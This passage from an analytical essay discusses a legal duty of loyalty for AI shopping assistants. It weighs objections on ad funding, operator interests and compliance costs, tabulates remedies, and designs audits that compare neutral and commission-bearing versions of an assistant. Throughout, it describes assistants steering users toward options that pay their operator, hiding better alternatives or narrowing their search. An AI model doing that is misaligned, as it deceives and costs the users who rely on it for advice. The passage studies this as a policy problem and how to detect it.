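The researchers also asked why returns rose. A duty can drive some advisers out of business by raising their costs, or it can directly stop them from giving bad advice. Their tests supported the direct effect, and their simulations suggested that a stricter duty would improve advice further.

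These studies are good evidence that a duty can change what advisers with conflicts of interest sell. It is less certain how well the results carry over to assistants. An annuity involves enough money to justify a complaint or a lawsuit, but nobody will sue over an extra dollar on batteries, so a regulator would have to act on many small losses at once.

Enforcement might also be easier with an assistant. If the operator cooperates, a regulator could have the assistant advise the same customer a thousand times, with a different commission each time. This test would be impossible with a human broker.

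### Objections to a duty

One objection is that ads pay for free access. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. It also cites a projection in internal documents that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. Communicate cites consumer research in which roughly four in five users would accept ads in exchange for free access.

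A duty of loyalty could still allow those ads, with a labelled ad for B underneath a recommendation of A, just as a newspaper can print an ad for a restaurant its critic dislikes. The people who told researchers they would accept ads presumably meant ads like this, not worse answers. Under the duty, operators would lose the extra revenue from letting payment change the recommendation. If the free service couldn't survive without that revenue, its users would already be funding it by making worse purchases.

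Operators also have legitimate interests. Nobody expects Walmart's assistant to send shoppers to Target. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes an adviser, who helps the buyer decide and may recommend buying nothing, from a seller's representative, who also tries to complete a suitable sale. Tannenbaum argues that a general assistant's reluctance to sell can be good, but that a shop needs a different kind of agent.

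In a pilot, Tannenbaum gave a model either general or sales instructions for five invented products. The model offered a concrete next step in all five cases with the sales instructions and in two with the general ones, but it clearly chose the right product in three cases with each. Five cases can't show much, and his company works on commercial uses of AI.

The distinction is sensible, though, and suggests that the duty should depend on the role the assistant appears to have. A chatbot on an airline's website can sell that airline's tickets. An assistant that came with the phone and answers questions about everything looks like an adviser, so people will expect advice. Alexa is a difficult case because it is a general household assistant that also sells things for a shop. When a user asks it for batteries, it is unclear whether they think they are talking to the assistant or the shop.

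The objection that preferences are vague is strongest against a duty to find the best option. "A good cheap flight" has no single correct answer, and a court shouldn't punish an assistant for guessing wrong about whether the user minds early departures. But vague preferences don't justify choosing based on commission. A duty could require the assistant to make a reasonable guess, ask when the answer matters, and consider only the user's interests in both cases.

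Owens and Law expect companies to argue that AI is too complex for anyone to guarantee its loyalty, and reply that this would be an argument against deploying it. Their reply goes too far, because an operator can measure how commissions affect recommendations without understanding how the model works internally. Complexity is therefore also a weak excuse for not measuring that effect.

Costs are a more serious problem. If audits and legal advice cost an operator $10 million a year, that is one cent per user for an operator with a billion users, but $10 per user for one with a million. A duty meant to protect people from powerful default assistants could then eliminate the small rivals they might have switched to. Exempting small operators would help, as would applying the strictest requirements only to expensive purchases or to assistants that can spend money without asking.

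### What each remedy reaches

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separating ads from answers | Advertisers buying a better place in the answer | Commissions, the operator's own products, missing options |
| Showing alternatives on request | A better option staying hidden after the assistant has found it | Options the assistant never found; users who don't ask |
| User-paid assistants | Dependence on advertisers | Commissions, unless the operator gives them up; thin searches |
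| Portable preferences | Staying with an assistant because it knows the user best | Steering by every assistant that receives the preferences |
| Independent audits | Steering that shows up only across many requests | Harm that occurs before the audit finds it |

Separating ads from answers is the easiest remedy, and OpenAI says it already does this. This separation would do nothing in the Lisbon case, because B pays a commission on the booking, not for an ad.

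Alternatives are most useful if people don't have to request them. When an assistant recommends an option that pays its operator, it could also name the best option it found that doesn't. "B costs $460, and the best flight that doesn't pay us is A, for $420" takes a few seconds to read aloud, so this could work on a smart speaker. Srinivasan proposes that assistants also show which sources they used, with links where possible. A user who checked these could discover that the assistant had searched only two airlines.

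A user-paid assistant earns the same fee whether it recommends A or B, as long as it takes no commission. But a fixed fee gives the operator a reason to save money on each request, perhaps by searching three websites instead of thirty. The user would then still not hear about D, but because of the limited search. Consumer Reports has built an assistant, AskCR, which relies on the organisation's product tests and is free from commercial influence. It is probably as close to an independent adviser as a shopper will get, but Consumer Reports can't test everything on sale.

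With portable preferences, a user could give two assistants the same file, containing, for example, "nonstop, and no departures before seven". That would make it easy to get a second opinion, which might turn up D. But a steering assistant could exploit the file. If the file recorded that the user would pay up to $50 more for convenience, the assistant could use that to identify B as an option it could probably sell them.

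Audits can cover more kinds of steering than the other remedies can, but only if they examine the product people use and measure the right things. Srinivasan suggests publishing how many agreements for the default position are non-exclusive, how many assistants have access to search data, and how often answers name their sources. These figures would be easy to collect and useful for judging competition, but an assistant could score perfectly on all of them while sending everyone to B.

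In a better audit, the auditors would submit real requests to the consumer product, compare the answers with a separate search of the market, and record any of the assistant's questions that ruled out good options. The operator could also give them a version of the product in which every option earned it the same amount. Comparing the two versions on the same requests would show whether money affected the search, the questions or the final choice. A preference trained into the model would appear in both versions, so the auditors would still need to know what the operator had rewarded during training.
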